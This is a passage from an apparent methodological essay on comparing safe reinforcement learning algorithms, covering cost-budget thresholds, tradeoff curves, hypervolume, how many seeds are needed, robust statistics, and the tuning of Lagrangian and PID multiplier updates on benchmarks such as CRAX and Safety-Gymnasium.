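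An algorithm's win count also depends on which other algorithms are compared. PPO-Lagrangian's two wins came on the easiest levels of Point Goal and Humanoid Velocity, and its PID variant was the runner-up on both. If Tomilin and colleagues had left out PPO-Lagrangian, the PID variant would have three wins instead of one, even though its own results would be the same. Closely related algorithms take wins from each other, so counting wins favors a method with no close relative in the comparison.

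Comparing algorithms in pairs reduces this problem. P3O has 8 wins and PPO-Lagrangian has 2. When only these two are compared by the same rule, P3O is ahead on 14 tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on 9, and both are over budget on the remaining task. P3O still leads, but by a much smaller ratio.

### A cost of 24.9 passes and 25.1 fails

On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, so it failed the cost constraint. PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS's return was about 8% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its cost was 0.2 units higher per episode.

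A gap of 0.2 is too small to measure reliably here. Each policy's cost is an average over 128 episodes, and the published figure averages ten seeds. If cost has a standard deviation of 10 across episodes, the standard error from 1,280 episodes is about 0.28 for each method and about 0.4 for the difference between them. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which would make both standard errors larger.

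Near misses like this are common. The table shows the CRAX results with the cut-off moved half a unit in either direction.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks at 24.5 | at 25 | at 25.5 | Wins at 24.5 | at 25 | at 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 23 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 16 | 20 | 22 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| P3O | 15 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| CRPO | 12 | 14 | 18 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

FOCOPS goes from being safe on two-thirds of the tasks to more than nine-tenths, and CRPO ties with P3O on safety and with FOCOPS on wins. The test at 24.5 is slightly unfair because the algorithms trained with a target of 25. P3O still ranks first in wins and PPO-Lagrangian first in safety under both changes, so those two findings are more dependable than the rankings in between.

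The pass rate also counts every failure as one unsafe task, no matter how far the cost exceeds the budget. P3O's seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, at most 16% over the budget, while unconstrained PPO reached a cost of 461 on the hardest level of Point Push. Reporting the average excess next to the pass rate would distinguish algorithms that slightly exceed the budget from those that greatly exceed it.

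Passing can be just as ambiguous. After 3 million steps on PointGoal, AS-SAC had a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4 against a limit of 25, and Milosevic and colleagues call it feasible. If 11.4 is the standard deviation between training runs and the costs are normally distributed, about 44% of runs would produce a policy over the limit.

A fixed limit is still right for some purposes, such as meeting a legal or physical requirement, where a policy even slightly over the limit is no use. An engineer in that position would want evidence that the true cost is below the limit, such as a 95% upper bound, because a sample mean can fall below it by chance. A benchmark could apply the same standard by labeling an algorithm feasible if its whole confidence interval for cost lies below the budget, infeasible if the whole interval lies above it, and undecided otherwise. On Point Goal, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian would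 probably both be undecided, and comparing them would show that FOCOPS earns more reward at about the same cost.

### Varying the preference

Instead of choosing one price for safety, Ramanujam and colleagues look at every possible one. For each environment in SafeOR-Gym, they keep the Pareto-efficient algorithms, meaning those for which no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower violation. They then score the survivors with

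$$S_\alpha = \alpha\tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where R̃ and C̃ are reward and violation, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the environment. At α = 0 only safety counts, and at α = 1 only reward counts. They calculate the score for 101 evenly spaced values of α, plot one line per algorithm, and name as best performing the algorithm that leads over the largest part of the range.

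TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. It was Pareto-efficient in seven of the eight environments, best performing in three, and within the cost budget of 25 in five, more than any other algorithm. CPO was second at meeting the budget, with four environments, but it was Pareto-efficient in only one and never best performing. SAC-Lagrangian met the budget in only two environments but was Pareto-efficient in four and best performing in two. Ranking by feasibility would put CPO well ahead of SAC-Lagrangian, but the preference score S_α ranks SAC-Lagrangian higher because the score doesn't take the budget into account.

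Ramanujam and colleagues warn that the rescaling can shrink large differences in violation, so that high-reward methods lead over a wider range of α. In an invented example, algorithm A has a reward of 100 and a cost of 400, B has a reward of 80 and a cost of 20, and C has zero reward and a cost of 10,000. The Pareto stage removes C, but if the scale is set by the highest and lowest values among all the tested algorithms, C still stretches the cost axis, and A's rescaled violation is only 0.04. A then leads for every α above 0.16, or 84% of the range, even though its cost is 16 times the budget. Without C, A and B would each lead for half of the range.

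Calling the algorithm with the longest lead the best also assumes that all values of α are equally plausible. Dividing the score by α gives R̃ − wC̃ with w = (1 − α)/α, which has the same form as the penalty on violation used above. With Safety Gym's 18-task figures as they stand, TRPO-Lagrangian leads for 56% of the α range and TRPO for 37%. If instead all values of w between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, TRPO leads for 58% of the range and TRPO-Lagrangian for 21%. The change in assumption moves the win from TRPO-Lagrangian, which nearly meets its budget, to TRPO, which ignores the budget. The plot of S_α is more useful than a single winner because readers can look up the result for their own preference.

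Any relative score can also rank a bad algorithm first. In SafeOR-Gym's deterministic environments, a conventional optimisation program can find the best reward possible with every constraint satisfied. Ramanujam and colleagues count an environment as solved to "reasonable optimality" if some algorithm gets within 35% of that reward with a violation below 25. No algorithm did so in three of the eight environments, yet TRPO-Lagrangian was still the best performer in two of those three, both factory scheduling problems. Few robotics benchmarks have a known optimum, so rankings on most of them cannot show how far the top algorithm is from the best possible result.

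### One point is not a tradeoff curve

All of these comparisons use one result per algorithm and task. In Safety Gym's table, CPO has more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's return and far more constraint violation. CPO may get more reward at any given cost, or it may have earned more only because it exceeded its cost budget. One result per algorithm is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Training TRPO-Lagrangian with a looser cost budget would help explain CPO's higher return in the table. On a task where PPO incurs a cost of 100, a normalised violation of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 69. If TRPO-Lagrangian achieved a higher return than CPO with a budget of 69, CPO's advantage in the table would be due to its exceeding the cost budget.

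The existing table does allow a weaker check that requires no extra training. Suppose an agent chooses at random before each episode between TRPO-Lagrangian's policy and TRPO's, using TRPO's about 52% of the time. Its normalised violation is then at most CPO's 0.593, and its return is 0.72. CPO's return is 0.784, so it does slightly better than this random mixture on average over the 18 tasks. An algorithm that fails this check is of little use at that level of cost.

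Drawing a full curve of reward against cost requires training each algorithm with several cost budgets. Tomilin and colleagues traced a short curve for PPO-Lagrangian using budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The horizontal axis should show the cost each policy incurred in fresh test episodes, not the budget it was given, because an algorithm can miss its target. For methods without a budget, such as PPOCost, the researcher varies the weight on cost instead.

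Here are two imaginary algorithms, each trained at three budgets that they meet exactly:

| Algorithm | Return at cost 10 | Return at cost 25 | Return at cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Y | 6 | 19 | 30 |

Algorithm X performs better at tight budgets and Y at loose ones. A study that tested only a budget of 25 would show X winning narrowly, but not the larger differences at tighter and looser budgets.

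### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a whole front to one number. With two measures it is an area, made up of all combinations of return and cost that some point on the front matches or beats, out to a reference point chosen in advance. Let V̂(b) be the highest return among an algorithm's tested policies that cost at most b, or zero if there are none. With a reference point at zero return and cost c, the hypervolume is

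$$HV = \int_0^{c} \hat{V}(b)\,db.$$

With c = 50, X scores 12 × 15 + 20 × 15 + 24 × 10 = 720 and Y scores 6 × 15 + 19 × 15 + 30 × 10 = 675. With c = 100, X scores 1,920 and Y scores 2,175. Changing only the reference point c therefore reverses the ranking, and the switch happens at c = 57.5.

Dividing HV by c gives the average return over all budgets from 0 to c, so ranking by HV assumes that every budget in that range matters equally. That is reasonable for a general-purpose algorithm whose future users might set any budget in the range. It is a poor summary for a team with a budget of 25, because when c = 50, budgets above 25 contribute 75% of X's score and 87% of Y's. Such a team would do better to compare V̂(25) directly.

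Adding a policy can never lower hypervolume, so an algorithm tested at ten budgets has an advantage over one tested at three. Extra seeds also give an advantage, even between identical algorithms, if the researcher pools all runs and draws the front around the best ones. If returns are normally distributed, the best of three runs averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. To avoid this, researchers can test every algorithm with the same budgets and number of seeds, and average the runs at each budget before drawing the front.

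### Comparing curves when both measures are noisy

An error bar on return alone understates the uncertainty, because an error in cost also moves a point along the curve. Around a cost of 25, X's return rises by 0.3 to 0.5 per unit of cost. If X's measured cost is too low by 3, its return at that cost looks too high by about 0.8 to 1.6, which could account for its whole lead of 1 over Y. Return and cost also tend to rise and fall together across seeds, since riskier policies get higher returns but violate the constraint more. Plotting one dot per run shows this pattern, which separate error bars for return and cost hide.

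Resampling accounts for both types of error at once. The researcher draws training runs at random with replacement, separately for each algorithm and budget, keeping each run's return and cost together. Each draw gives a new pair of curves, from which the researcher reads the difference in return at the same cost. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms an interval. If the interval at a cost of 25 includes zero, the experiment has not shown which algorithm is better at that cost.

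Two algorithms should be compared only over the range of costs that both reached, because extending a curve beyond its data is guesswork. Computing confidence intervals at many different costs also raises the chance of a false finding. With ten independent comparisons at the 95% level, the chance of at least one spurious difference is about 40%. The chance is lower for neighbouring points on a curve, because they are not independent, but a claim that one algorithm is better across the whole range still needs a wider confidence band than a claim about one budget.

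The main obstacle to comparing algorithms at several cost budgets is the amount of training. Tomilin and colleagues say their full evaluation, with ten seeds and a single budget, takes two weeks on one GPU, so five budgets would take about ten weeks. They estimate that the single-budget evaluation would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. A compromise that needs less training is to run the usual comparison at one budget, then trace curves for the two or three leading algorithms on the tasks where the budget is binding.

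## How many training runs does a reliable comparison need?

Changing only the seed can produce a very different policy, because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a narrow gap between hazards or by a longer, safer route. If its first random actions take it through the gap without touching a hazard, the next update makes it more likely to take the gap again. Most of the later data then comes from the gap, and the robot may never learn how good the longer route is. With another seed, the robot hits a hazard early, the Lagrange multiplier rises, and the robot settles on the longer route.

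Testing one policy for longer does not reveal this variation. If a researcher trains n runs and tests each for m episodes, the standard error of the algorithm's average cost is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}},$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation of true mean cost between runs and σ_ep is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Take σ_run = 5 and σ_ep = 10. One run tested for 1,280 episodes gives a standard error of 5.0, while ten runs tested for 128 episodes each give 1.6. The number of test episodes is the same, but in the first case almost all of the uncertainty comes from having trained only once.

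A result can therefore be statistically significant within every run and still not hold for the algorithm. *Why2Speak* (2026), on reinforcement learning with language models, reports effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three runs of the same training objective, each significant on that run's own data. In the DarkRoom task of Kwon and colleagues, the 95% interval for the difference in cost between A-Lag and Safe AD excludes zero, yet A-Lag had the lower cost in only two of the three seeds. The interval accounts for variation among test tasks but not among trained networks. In CarGoal and Ant, all three seeds agreed on which method had the lower cost, but such agreement would occur 25% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

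Adding seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of environments. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory in small grid worlds, using 64 test maps. For one network, the uncertainty from having only 64 maps already exceeded a target of ±5 percentage points, so no number of seeds could have achieved that precision for new maps.

### The same algorithm against itself

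Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO ten times on the HalfCheetah running task, changing only the seed, then averaged five runs into one learning curve and the other five into another. The two curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. They also pointed out that some papers reported only the best few of several runs. This is especially misleading for a safety claim, because if an algorithm produces an unsafe policy in 20% of runs, the best three of ten will almost always all be safe.

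Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often a statistical test finds a false difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs and counted how often the test found a significant difference. With five runs per group and a nominal error rate of 5%, a bootstrap test was wrong about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time.

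A comparison with too few runs can also miss a real difference. In another experiment, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm whose average returns over five runs were 3,523 and 4,905. They calculated that Welch's test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five runs and 19% with ten.

The usual sample-size formula makes the cost of precision clear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each algorithm needs

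$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for a measured standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. A gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 needs 44 and a gain of 2 needs 99. The spread has to come from a pilot study, and Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs for that, because a standard deviation estimated from a few runs tends to be too low.

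### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Few research groups can do a hundred runs per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to draw more reliable conclusions from the three to ten runs that were typical at the time. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs would have reported. The median score across games, the field's usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty became small.

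They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which Milosevic and colleagues also use. To compute it, the researcher rescales the scores so that tasks are comparable, pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For example, suppose four runs on one task score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and four on another score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0. Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores leaves 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the interquartile mean is 0.65, while the ordinary mean is 0.89. If the best run had scored 30 instead of 3, the ordinary mean would be 4.26 and the interquartile mean would still be 0.65.

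The second tool, the stratified bootstrap, gives a confidence interval for such a summary. The researcher resamples training runs as for reward–cost curves, but separately for each task, drawing as many runs as the task has. They then pool the drawn runs from all tasks and calculate the interquartile mean. Repeating this many times gives a spread of means, which determines the interval.

Stratified sampling draws runs within each task, which keeps the mix of tasks fixed. The interval therefore estimates how much the summary would change with new runs on the same tasks, but not how the algorithm would do on other tasks.

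Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm and found them accurate with about ten or more runs per game, but too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. In one example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), bootstrap intervals became accurate at about 20 runs and the average at 30. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the number of tasks. Ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores to resample, while Colas and colleagues resampled runs on a single task.

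With three runs on one task, a 95% bootstrap interval always extends from the lowest run to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three with replacement, and one of them picks the lowest run every time. That draw has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, and the same is true for the highest run. If scores are symmetric around their true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, so the interval misses the mean five times as often as it should.

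### Twenty seeds in CRAX

To measure seed variation on the safe RL benchmark CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They then calculated how the 95% confidence interval for the final score narrowed as they added seeds. Averaged over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and cost, the distance from the mean to either end of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They describe the gains beyond five seeds as small and use ten for their main results.

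Whether ±22% is narrow enough depends on the claim. Around a cost of 25, the interval runs from 19.5 to 30.5, which is too wide to establish that an algorithm meets a budget of 25. Percentages also suit cost poorly because a method whose cost varies between 0 and 0.4 has a large relative spread but always stays within that budget.

With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where a run occasionally fails to learn anything useful. (The paper gives the 30% for ten seeds in one place and for 20 in another. If the spread between runs is stable, 30% at ten seeds should shrink to about 20% at 20.) The spread also depends on the algorithm. In the experiments of *Safe Score Matching* (2026), one of the older methods, RAC, had by far the largest spread in reward across seeds, so a seed count that suits one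 method can be too low for another in the same table.

Even on the easy tasks, the closest comparisons are unreliable. On Point Goal, the half-width of 5% corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of almost 2 for a cost near 25, if cost varies as much as the average suggests. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian differ in cost by 0.2 on that task, and by the formula above, detecting a true difference of that size would take over a thousand runs of each.

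On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs had similar scores by chance. Even when scores are normally distributed, three runs have a 22% chance of showing a standard deviation less than half the true one. A researcher who stops at three seeds because the error bars look small will therefore tend to stop when they are too small.

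### An average over runs can hide an unsafe policy

Suppose three runs end with costs of 10, 15 and 45, and the budget is 25. The average is 23.3, which is within budget, but the third policy is far over it. Someone who trains the algorithm once could end up with a policy like the third.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) appears to contain an example of this. On the DroneRun task, its method had a normalised cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 over three seeds, against a limit of 1, and so counts as safe. Costs cannot be negative, so if 1.18 is the standard deviation between seeds, two runs must have had a cost of about 0 and the third a cost of about 2, twice the limit.

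The paper also gives results for six seeds as evidence of stability, with a cost of 0.74 ± 0.67 on the same task. At least one of those six runs must have been over the limit too. The six seeds are supposed to include the original three, but the same results can't have gone into both averages. On DroneCircle, the average cost was 0.23 with three seeds, which adds up to 0.69, and 0.02 with six, which adds up to only 0.12. Perhaps the researchers retrained or retested the first three policies and got different costs.

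The interquartile mean makes this problem worse because it drops the least safe runs, and pooling over tasks can hide even more. If an algorithm far exceeds the cost budget in every run on two of a benchmark's eight tasks, the pooled interquartile mean drops exactly those runs. The statistic is still suitable for return, as long as cost gets a different summary.

An experiment with few seeds may also miss unsafe runs entirely. If an algorithm produces an unsafe policy in 20% of runs, the chance of seeing none is 0.8³ = 51% with three seeds and 0.8¹⁰ = 11% with ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe policy requires 14 seeds at this failure rate, 29 at a rate of 10%, and 59 at 5%.

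### Four ways to report cost over several runs

Three imaginary algorithms, each trained ten times with a budget of 25, illustrate how the possible summaries differ. The last column gives a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the mean, based on the t-distribution.

| Algorithm | Costs of the ten runs | Mean cost | Share of feasible runs | Worst run | Upper bound on mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
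| P | 15 in eight, 55 in two | 23 | 80% | 55 | 32.8 |
| Q | 22 in five, 24 in five | 23 | 100% | 24 | 23.6 |
| R | 25.5 in five, 26.5 in five | 26 | 0% | 26.5 | 26.3 |

P and Q have the same mean cost. The upper bound distinguishes them only because ten runs are too few to estimate P's mean precisely. With 200 runs in the same proportions, P's upper bound falls to 24.9 and P passes, although a fifth of its policies still have costs more than twice the budget.

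The share of feasible runs estimates how likely a single training run is to be feasible. The estimate is noisy because each run gives only a yes or a no. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty, and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses it for the probability that a new training run succeeds. If all 50 of its runs succeed, the 95% interval is 92.9% to 100%. When all n runs succeed, the lower end is n/(n + 3.84), which is only 72% for ten runs. For P, with eight feasible runs out of ten, the interval is 49% to 94%.

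Comparing two algorithms by the share of runs that learn a task takes far more runs than most papers have. *Memory or a Clock?* calculates that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in that share would take 93 seeds, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take 369.

The share of feasible runs also doesn't measure how far each run is from the budget. R has no feasible runs and P has eight, but many engineers would prefer R because its policies all exceed the budget by at most 6%. A graph can show both the share and the distance. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value. For cost, the equivalent curve shows the share of runs at or below each value, so its height at the budget of 25 is the share of feasible runs. P's curve reaches 80% at a cost of 15 and stays flat until 55, while R's rises from 0 to 100% just above the budget.

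The percentage of safe tasks in CRAX differs from this share of feasible runs because Tomilin and colleagues average the ten runs on a task before comparing the result with the budget. An algorithm that behaved like P on all 24 tasks would count as safe on 100% of them, even though only 80% of its runs were feasible.

The worst run is simple to report, but it tends to get worse as a researcher adds seeds, so it makes more thorough experiments look worse. It is more useful when reported with the number of runs. With 95% confidence, at least 74% of future runs will have a cost no higher than the worst of ten runs. The figure is 37% for the worst of three runs and 86% for the worst of 20. These are simple tolerance intervals, which cover a stated share of runs instead of the mean. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) uses tolerance intervals to compare an algorithm's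 worst runs under different settings.

Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a fixed share of the worst results. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposes CVaR as a complement to interquartile measures because those measures cut off the tails. For P, the CVaR of the worst 20% of runs is 55, and it would stay close to 55 with more seeds. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to the test episodes of fixed policies, but not to variation between training runs. It measures that with an interquartile range, which would miss a small share of very bad runs.

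A low share of feasible runs matters less if a team can train in simulation, test each policy properly and discard the failures. P is usable under those conditions, because the chance that two runs both fail is only 4%. The same failure rate is much more serious when the agent learns on a physical machine, or when the team cannot run enough test episodes to recognise a bad policy.

### How many seeds researchers use

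*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states on its project page that the vast majority of published safe RL benchmark results do not account for the uncertainty from a limited number of training runs. Papers from 2025 and 2026 usually report some measure of spread, but most still use between three and ten seeds. The examples below are not a systematic sample, and the last row comes from outside safe RL.

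| Seeds | Chance of seeing no unsafe policy if 20% of runs produce one | Lower end of the 95% interval for the share of feasible runs, if all are feasible | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 44% | Kwon and colleagues; *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (main results) |
| 5 | 33% | 57% | Wagner and colleagues; Belouadah and colleagues |
| 10 | 11% | 72% | Tomilin and colleagues (main results); *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* |
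| 20 | 1% | 84% | Tomilin and colleagues (seed study) |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 93% | *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* |

When computing time is limited, it is better to vary the number of seeds with the difficulty of the task than to use the same number for every task. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes using three seeds on the easy setting of the driving simulator MetaDrive, five on the medium one and ten on the hard one. The CRAX results suggest that extra seeds help most on hard tasks, where some runs fail completely. Fixing the numbers in advance, or adding the same number for every algorithm, is safer, because a researcher who adds seeds only until the preferred method is ahead will find false improvements.

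Using the same seeds for every algorithm can make each run more informative. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) treats the seed as the unit of comparison and analyses the differences within each pair of runs. If both algorithms have the same spread and their results have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

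When two algorithms are run on the same seeds, a correlation of 0.5 between their results halves the number of seeds needed, and a correlation of zero gives no benefit. The correlation has to be measured, because algorithms that start with the same layouts and initial weights may soon visit different states and use their random numbers differently. Sharing seeds also doesn't show how the algorithms would perform on other seeds.

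A few seeds can be enough when the difference is large. Ray and colleagues used only three per task in Safety Gym, but they averaged over 54 runs of each algorithm, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the wide gap in violation between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. For their six-task subset, they averaged over only 18 runs of each algorithm, and a new set of seeds could easily reverse TRPO-Lagrangian's lead of 0.001 in cost rate over PPO-Lagrangian.

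## How much do results depend on hyperparameter tuning?

Changing a hyperparameter, a number the researcher chooses before training, such as the size of each policy update, can affect a result more than changing the algorithm. On one CRAX task, changing a hyperparameter unrelated to safety tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return and put it ahead of a method that had earned twice as much before the change. More training runs give a more precise estimate of how an algorithm performs with one set of hyperparameters, but not of how it would perform with others.

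### A multiplier that corrects too late

Lagrangian methods have two important hyperparameters of their own, the starting value of the multiplier and the step size η in its update,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{cost} - d)\big).$$

Suppose an agent has a cost of 60 per episode, a budget of 25 and a multiplier of 0, and that it needs a multiplier of about 2 to come within budget. With η = 0.001, each update adds 0.035, so the agent stays over budget for nearly 60 updates. With η = 0.1, the first update adds 3.5, which makes the multiplier too high, and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily until the multiplier comes down.

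The multiplier λ can take much longer to fall than to rise. Cost is never negative, so one update lowers λ by at most ηd. With η = 0.01 and a budget of d = 25, the largest decrease is 0.25 per update, while a single batch with an average cost of 200 raises λ by 1.75. With a budget of 10, the largest decrease is 0.1.

Even a moderate step size can make the cost swing around the budget. Stooke and colleagues explain this with an equation from mechanics, which has a simple version. Let e be the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, and let λ* be the multiplier that would hold cost steady. If cost rises while λ is below λ* and falls while it is above, then

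$$\frac{de}{dt} = k(\lambda^* - \lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -k\eta\, e,$$

where k is how quickly the policy responds. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so the cost swings back and forth for ever. Real training usually has some friction, but often not enough to stop the swings quickly.

The PID update adds friction. Its main addition is a proportional term, K_P times the current excess, which rises as soon as cost goes over budget and vanishes as soon as cost returns. The equation becomes

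$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} + kK_P\frac{de}{dt} + k\eta\, e = 0.$$

The table shows this model's results with k = 1 for an agent that starts exactly on budget with λ too low by 2. In the last column, K_P is just large enough to prevent any swing below the budget.

| Step size η | Updates per full swing | First peak over budget | First peak with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 199 | 63 | 23 |
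| 0.01 | 63 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

Larger steps look better in every row because the model leaves out noise. If a batch's average cost is 20 too high by chance, a step size of 0.1 raises λ by 2 in one update, which is as large as the entire correction the agent needed.

Stooke and colleagues observed both effects. With the four-legged Doggo robot on the hardest Goal level and a cost limit of 50, larger step sizes made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but return eventually fell. On a Button task, a step size of 0.1 sent the multiplier from one extreme to the other in the early updates, so the agent alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost.

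Stooke and colleagues base their claim that PID control is more robust to tuning on sweeps of the step size with the proportional gain, K_P, set to 0, 0.25 or 1. On the Doggo Goal task, the proportional term reduced most swings to the level of noise for step sizes above 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high for step sizes up to 0.1. For step sizes below 0.1, the term also reduced the total excess cost over training, averaged over four runs per setting, on all four tasks they tested. Researchers who use it therefore have a wide range of acceptable step sizes, but they also have to choose K_P. Stooke and colleagues chose their values by hand and present that as a sign of how easy the method is to use.

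A good step size also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, λ* becomes ten times larger, and the same η takes about ten times as long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues fix this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part, so that λ = 1 always gives them equal weight. With this correction, they got nearly identical learning curves on Point Goal whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

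### Automatic updates against the best fixed multiplier

A multiplier that settles quickly may still settle at a poor value. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) evaluates automatic updates by first mapping what every fixed multiplier achieves on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push, all at Level 1), and in the other four a walking or running robot (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) must stay within a speed limit.

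They trained PPO on each task with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training, which gives a curve for each as λ rises. Plotting return against cost gives a tradeoff curve that doesn't depend on the choice of budget.

They chose two budgets per task and, for each, read off λ*, the value of λ at which the cost curve crosses the budget. For each budget they trained ten runs with λ fixed at λ*, ten with the ordinary update and ten with the PID update. The whole study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours.

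The best multiplier, λ*, varied widely between tasks, even though Spoor and colleagues used the rescaling that gives λ a consistent meaning. With a budget of 25, λ* was 0.73 on Push, 0.8 on Circle, 2.31 on Goal and 4.33 on Button. Tightening the budget to 10 roughly doubled λ* on Goal and Button, to 4.67 and 7.95. For the Hopper robot, λ* was 1.11 with a budget of 25 and 0.07 with 400.

A fixed multiplier can also be hard to tune because cost may jump as λ changes. In the example from the first section, the robot chooses its fast policy, with a cost of 60, when λ is just below 0.2, and its careful policy, with a cost of 20, when λ is just above 0.2. No fixed value reliably produces a cost of 25. A similar jump may have occurred on Circle. The cost curve suggested that λ = 0.8 would give a cost of 25, but the new runs averaged 4.75, and raising λ to 1.07 lowered this only to 3.91. Spoor and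 colleagues attribute such misses to the smoothing they applied to the curves, which would blur a sudden drop.

Across eight tasks and two budgets, there are 16 comparisons:

| | Fixed λ* | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost within budget | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Highest return among methods within budget | 2 | 7 | 6 |

In the remaining comparison, Goal with a budget of 25, all three methods exceeded the budget, with costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8.

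The automatic updates did well against λ*, a multiplier chosen with the help of 250 training runs per task. But λ* was far from a perfect standard. It went over budget in seven cases, and on Ant with a budget of 25 its return was −2,602 ± 6,697, while both automatic updates had returns above 3,300. A better comparison would have retrained with several multipliers near λ* and used the best one.

The best update rule also changed with the budget. The ordinary update was best on Goal, Button and Push with a budget of 10, while the PID update was best on Circle, Button and Push with a budget of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best, and recommend testing at several budgets, some where the tradeoff curve is steep and some where it is flatter. Their recommended budgets, such as 15 and 40 for Goal and 10 and 50 for Push, do not include 25.

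I think the results are weaker evidence about PID control than they appear in the table. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, as they acknowledge, with both K_P and the step size at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With this K_P, the proportional term raises λ by only 0.01 when the cost is 100 over budget, so it adds almost no damping.

The small step size probably also explains some of the PID method's violations. The ordinary update used a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times larger. On Goal with a budget of 10, λ had to rise from its starting value of 1 to about 4.67. If λ changes once per 20,000-step epoch, a run has 1,750 updates, and the cost would have to exceed the budget by an average of 21 throughout for λ to reach 4.67 by the end. The PID runs finished with a cost of 27.5, which is 17.5 over budget, as one would expect if λ were still rising. On Circle, where λ* was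 1.07 and the starting value was therefore about right, the PID method met the same budget easily.

The tradeoff curves also depend on the training method as well as the task. Hopper's curve is steep for costs below about 25, flat up to about 300, and then steep again. A curve of the best achievable policies couldn't steepen again like this, because choosing at random between two policies could do better in the flat region. More training or different settings might therefore change the curve, and λ* with it. In a smaller experiment on Circle, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, SAC-Lagrangian's curve had a different shape from PPO's.

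### Cost stays put while return moves

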